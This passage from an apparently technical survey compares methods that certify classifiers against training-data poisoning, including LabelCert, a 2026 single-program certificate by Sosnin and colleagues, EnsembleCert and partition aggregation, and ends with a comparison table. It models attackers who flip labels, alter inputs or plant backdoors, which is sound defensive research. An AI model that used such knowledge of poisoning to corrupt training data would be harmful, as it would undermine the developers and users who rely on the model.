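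Even the narrowest possible intervals do not give an exact certificate. In the test with 128 points, each end of each weight's interval came from some label flip, but no single flip produced all of those ends. A small number of test points therefore remained uncertified even though no flip could change their class.

### The whole training run in one program

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues removed this last source of looseness by putting the attack, every gradient step and the final predictions into a single optimisation problem. The problem does not replace the weights with intervals between steps, so it describes exactly the models that the attacker can produce.

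For each training point $i$, a binary variable $s_i$ is 1 if the attacker alters the point, and $\sum_i s_i\le n$ enforces the budget. Other variables hold the altered input and label. For each training step, the program has a copy of all the weights and computes

$$u=Wz+b,\qquad \theta^{(\tau)}=\theta^{(\tau-1)}-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\delta_i .$$

Here $z$ is the signal entering a layer, $u$ is the result, $B$ is the batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\delta_i$ is the gradient for point $i$. The product $Wz$ makes the program quadratic, because both factors depend on the attack. Each ReLU unit needs a binary variable to indicate whether it is active, and the hinge loss needs one to indicate whether a point falls short of the margin.

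With labels $\tilde y_i$ of 0 and 1, the derivative of the hinge loss with respect to the score should be $-(2\tilde y_i-1)h_i$, where $h_i$ is that last binary variable. The paper gives $-2\tilde y_ih_i$, which is probably a misprint. With the printed formula, points with label 0 would have no effect on training.

The program ends with one binary variable per test point for the predicted class, and the solver maximises the number of errors. All test points share one attack, so the result is a collective certificate. With other objectives, the same program covers targeted attacks and backdoors, and it can model attackers who replace whole training points.

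As with LabelCert, a solver that runs out of time still returns a real attack and a valid bound. The certificate is exact when the attack reaches the bound.

The formulation covers ReLU networks, but all the experiments used a single linear layer. Besides the synthetic data described earlier, Sosnin and colleagues used 80 flowers from the Iris dataset, where an attacker could replace eight of them, and 320 patients from a diabetes dataset, where the attacker could shift 50 training labels by up to 0.5. The best attack on the diabetes data made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On these small datasets, earlier methods that bound the weights step by step certified 0% accuracy.

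Hidden layers would make the program far larger. The Iris run had 16 training steps with batches of 20, so adding one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units would require 16 × 20 × 1,000 = 320,000 binary variables for the units alone. LabelCert's program for 80 labels has 240 binary variables, regardless of network depth or the number of training steps, because the kernel already accounts for the architecture.

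### Which certificate was the first to be exact?

Sabanayagam and colleagues presented LabelCert as the first exact certificate for neural networks against a poisoning attack. Sosnin and colleagues later described their method as enabling "the first exact certification of training-time robustness". The two claims are compatible if each is limited to what its method certifies.

LabelCert certifies an SVM with a neural tangent kernel, which stands in for an infinitely wide network after training has converged. This model has no random seed, and the attacker can only flip labels. The 2026 method of Sosnin and colleagues certifies the weights at the end of a run of gradient descent with a fixed seed, data order and number of steps, and its attacker can change inputs as well as labels. Of the two, LabelCert was the first to give exact results for a model derived from a network with hidden layers.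 The 2026 method was the first to give exact results for an unmodified training run without trying every attack, but its published results do not yet include a network with a hidden layer.

Sosnin and colleagues point out that LabelCert's kernel is exact only at infinite width, so its guarantees may be incomplete for finite networks. They understate the problem, because the guarantees can also be unsound when the SVM's margin is smaller than the gap between its output and the network's.

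The 2026 program and LabelCert could be compared directly on a linear classifier, because its SVM equivalent is exact. The comparison would require adding the SVM's penalty to the program's gradient steps and running enough steps to converge. On the same 100 points, the program's worst-case number of changed predictions should then match LabelCert's collective result. That many steps might make the program too slow, so a dataset of 10 or 20 points would be a more realistic start.

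### Combining certificates

EnsembleCert accepts any certificate for its members, so it can combine partition aggregation with other methods. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this with finite models by bounding the weights of each member. This certificate only tests whether a prediction survives a given budget, so they raised the budget until the test failed. The first budget that failed gave a lower bound on the number of flips needed to change the member's vote to any other class, and using this bound for every other class is safe but pessimistic.

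The combined certificate gave a much stronger guarantee than the vote-gap formula. But each member was a single linear layer, and the repeated tests took so much computation that the experiment covered only CIFAR-10 with few partitions. The method is still attractive for a developer who already has an ensemble, since it improves the guarantee without changing the predictions. If a member's certificate fails at the first flip, the developer can assume, as usual, that one flip is enough to change that member's vote.

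The same aggregation could cover small changes to inputs if the certifier knew how many points in each group an attacker must alter to change that member's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider efficient certificates of this kind an open problem. For fully connected networks with a small C, however, sorting the largest possible reductions gives such a count, as explained above.

The partition would also have to change, because sorting the points by their inputs is safe only if the attacker cannot alter the inputs. Otherwise, one edit could move a point in the order and shift many others into different groups. Assigning each point to a group by a trusted record number would avoid this. Any shared features would have to come from data that the attacker cannot alter.

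### Choosing a certificate

The table lists the main options. "Deterministic" means that the proof holds with certainty for the object in the second column.

| Method | What it certifies | Attacks | Guarantee | Published scale or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelCert | SVM equivalent to an infinitely wide network | Label flips | Deterministic, exact | Up to a few hundred labels |
| ScaLabelCert | Small-C SVM or kernel regression | Label flips | Deterministic, exact | 50,000 to 60,000 labels |
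| QPCert | SVM equivalent to an infinitely wide network | Bounded input changes, backdoors | Deterministic, incomplete | Up to 140 labels |
| Partition aggregation | Vote among separately trained models | Label flips, added or removed points | Deterministic, incomplete | MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 or more models |
| EnsembleCert | The same kind of vote, with certified members | Label flips | Deterministic, exact for two classes if the members' certificates are exact | MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
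| Randomised smoothing | Linear classifier averaged over label noise | Label flips | Deterministic with a computed bound, probabilistic with sampling; incomplete | MNIST and CIFAR-10 features |
| Interval bounds on weights | One finite network, for a fixed seed and data order | Label flips, input changes, replaced points, backdoors | Deterministic, incomplete | Fine-tuning the last layers of convolutional networks |
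| MIBP-Cert | Parameters that training on altered data can reach | Changes to continuous or discrete data | Deterministic, incomplete | Has to solve mixed-integer programs to bound training steps |
| Whole run in one program | One training run, for a fixed seed and data order | Label flips, input changes, replaced points, backdoors | Deterministic, exact if the solver finishes | Linear models with 80 to 320 training points |

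False labels are the easiest threat to certify against for a developer who can choose the model. If trusted data provides good features, a linear classifier or kernel regression with ScaLabelCert gives an exact answer for a large dataset. The developer can deploy the certified model itself if it is a linear classifier, so the gap between finite and infinite width does not arise.

If the attacker can add or remove training points and the dataset is large enough to split, partition aggregation is the most practical choice. If the developer must keep an existing network and training procedure, bounds on the weights apply directly, but they may be too loose to certify anything after many training steps. If there are very few labels and the attacker can flip only one or two, retraining the network on every possible labelling is simpler than any of these methods and gives an exact result for the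 chosen seed.

A developer comparing published certificates should check the accuracy without an attack as well as the certified radius. They should also check whether the budget applies to each batch or to the whole dataset, and whether the attacker can choose a new attack for each test point. For example, a median of 219 flips in one paper and a collective accuracy at five flips in another measure different things.
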